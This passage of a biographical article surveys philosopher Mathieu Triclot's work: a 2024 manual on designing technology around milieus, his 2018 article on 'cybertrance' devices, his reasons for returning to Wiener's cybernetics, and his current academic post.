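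This approach differs from the search for "social acceptability", in which designers finish a product and then persuade people to accept it. Rey and Simoncini's examples include a French minister who said people didn't understand what the StopCovid contact-tracing app was for and promised to explain it better. They recommend leaving the technical components open to change for as long as possible, even if the fieldwork ends up redefining the project. They also criticise their own work for neglecting repair and the mining of raw materials.

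### The manual and its readers

The method now has a manual, *Prendre soin des milieux* ("Taking care of milieus"), which Éditions Matériologiques published in April 2024. The publisher lists Triclot (2024) as editor of the 458-page volume, and he also wrote its chapter on the notion of milieu. Rey and Simoncini's account of the fire station is chapter 8.

Earlier, Lamard, Lenay and Triclot (2017) asked what the word "technology" covers today, and thanked a colleague, Sacha Loeve, for a document containing nearly 80 definitions. The manual moves attention away from the technical object altogether. This shift came up when the philosopher Xavier Guchet, of the university of technology at Compiègne, discussed the book with François Jaujard, of the École des Mines engineering school in Saint-Étienne. In the summary of their discussion, *A propos de « Prendre soin des milieux »* (Guchet and Jaujard,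 2025), one speaker, evidently Jaujard, thanks Guchet for helping the audience to see beyond the object.

The summary links the book to two older French thinkers. The sociologist Georges Friedmann distinguished the natural milieu from the technical one, and the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan treated human technique as part of the living world. On this view, anyone studying a technique should study activity, gesture and the body. The object becomes a "folded object" that contains a whole technical milieu. RESponSE may be an example, since a jacket with a heart sensor would have brought with it the certificate of fitness and the suspicion of doctors. The summary is friendly and explains the book's ideas without raising objections or testing the method.

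Triclot has also headed the "Unité des Technologies et des Sciences de l'Homme" (roughly, "Unit for Technologies and Human Sciences"), a scientific interest group, which is a form of cooperation between French research institutions. According to the biography in Issue, the group promotes technological research in the humanities and social sciences. RESponSE fits that description, because the social scientists there changed the device instead of commenting on it afterwards. The biography was online by April 2024, so Triclot had become head by then, but when he started and whether he still holds the position are unknown.

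### Cybertrance

While this design work was under way, Triclot returned to cybernetics with *Cybertrance Devices* (2018), an article in the journal *SubStance* about machines of the 1960s and 1970s that people used to alter their own consciousness. He defines these devices by their purpose, their movement between military-funded university research and the counterculture, and their association with mystical experience. He covers four kinds: psychedelic multimedia installations, flickering lights, biofeedback devices (which let people follow signals from their own bodies) and later computer versions.

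The article extends Triclot's interest in the trance of arcade games, but here the users set out to disturb their ordinary state of mind. Triclot does not make the comparison, but a biofeedback device returns a measurement to the person whose body produced it, whereas the firefighters feared that the measurements from their jacket would go to someone else.

Triclot follows Fred Turner and others who found plenty of exchange between the counterculture and the world of technology, though historians often describe the counterculture as hostile to technology. His best example is the *Whole Earth Catalog* (1968–1972), which Stewart Brand edited for people living in self-sufficient communes. It contained notes on Wiener alongside reviews of farm tools and instructions for building a dome. It opened with cybernetic theory and ended with psychedelics and mysticism.

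Triclot explains this meeting by pointing to a change within cybernetics. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that the same analysis of behaviour applied to both living things and machines. One of their models was a torpedo that corrects its course towards a moving target. The same year, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that a network of neurons could in principle compute whatever a universal machine could.

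John von Neumann came to doubt that this explained much. In a letter to Wiener of 29 November 1946, he called the result "devastatingly general" because it showed that a brain could carry out programs but not how it did so. He later suggested in print that the simplest description of something as complex as the brain might be the brain itself. By 1956 he was stressing how differently brains and computers work. Triclot sees this as a reversal of the old relation, in which the machine had served as the model for the organism.

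Triclot presents J. C. R. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" and Douglas Engelbart's plans to augment human intellect as alternatives to artificial intelligence. He finds in both the idea that if people and machines work differently, together they may do something that neither could do alone. The makers of cybertrance devices took this idea further. Cyberneticians had studied how feedback keeps a system stable, but users of these devices deliberately upset that stability.

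The idea of coupling explains why cybernetics appealed to people who wanted new experiences, but it is harder to show that they learned the idea from von Neumann or Wiener. In a passage Triclot quotes, Brand recalls spending three years looking through books for a clear link between cybernetic and religious thinking about whole systems, without finding one. His search is good evidence of the attraction, but weaker evidence that a doctrine passed from one group to the other. Triclot allows for this when he says that some borrowings were complete misreadings and that misreadings still deserve study.

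Triclot also uses the devices to explain why the vocabulary of cybernetics spread widely even though the original American group did not last beyond the mid-1950s and never established a university discipline. Historians have blamed the group's collapse on personal quarrels, the politics of Cold War science and competition from artificial intelligence. Triclot suggests that the collapse may have helped the vocabulary spread, because no institution remained to control what "cybernetics" meant.

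### Returning to Wiener in 2024

Triclot gives four reasons for going back to cybernetics in *Ontology and politics of information in the first cybernetics*, his chapter in the collection edited by Yuk Hui.

Triclot first suggests that a cybernetics for the twenty-first century may already exist under other names. In the opening pages of his chapter in Hui's volume, he distinguishes the first cybernetics of Wiener and his colleagues from a second, concerned with self-organisation, whose leading figures included Heinz von Foerster and Francisco Varela. A third may now be starting, which he associates with companies including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. He points to machine learning, which revived the neural networks that cyberneticians had pioneered, and to the automated factory, which Wiener had compared to a complete animal with sense organs.

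This is compatible with the 2018 article, where artificial intelligence was the rival that helped to push cybernetics aside, because that early artificial intelligence worked mainly by manipulating symbols, while today's systems learn through artificial neural networks.

His second reason is that the first cyberneticians criticised their technologies while still developing them. Triclot values this because the philosophy came from inside the technical work. The third is that they conceived of information as a physical signal, an idea he thinks could support criticism of digital technology today.

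The fourth is a warning that nobody can apply the old arguments to the present as they stand, because the way people produce science and technology has changed profoundly. Triclot wants to use the distance between the two periods to see what is specific to the present one, so a failed comparison with Wiener's time can be as informative as a successful one.

He takes the same approach to Wiener's politics in his article on the "cyber-world". There he lists axioms about information, governing machines and robots, which follow a more general axiom that politics must take account of how people produce knowledge. He introduces them all as axioms that Wiener "might spell out". They are Triclot's reconstruction of Wiener, who did not publish them as a programme in this form. Triclot says he wants to find out which parts of the cyberneticians' position have become obsolete, and he does not offer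 the axioms as a guide to the present.

### His present post

Triclot signed the 2018 article as a *maître de conférences* in philosophy in the RECITS team at FEMTO-ST. The Issue biography lists the same rank and team. It was online by April 2024, the latest date for which his post is reasonably certain. The same wording was still online in June 2026, but the biography is undated, so this is weak evidence that he still held the post.

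RECITS was still active in 2025. FEMTO-ST's *Maitre de conférences Histoire des techniques et humanités numériques* (2025), a recruitment notice for a historian of technology, names Nathalie Kroichvili of UTBM as the team's head but does not show whether Triclot was a member. There is no sign that he has obtained the HDR. His latest known works are the manual and the chapter on Wiener, both from 2024.
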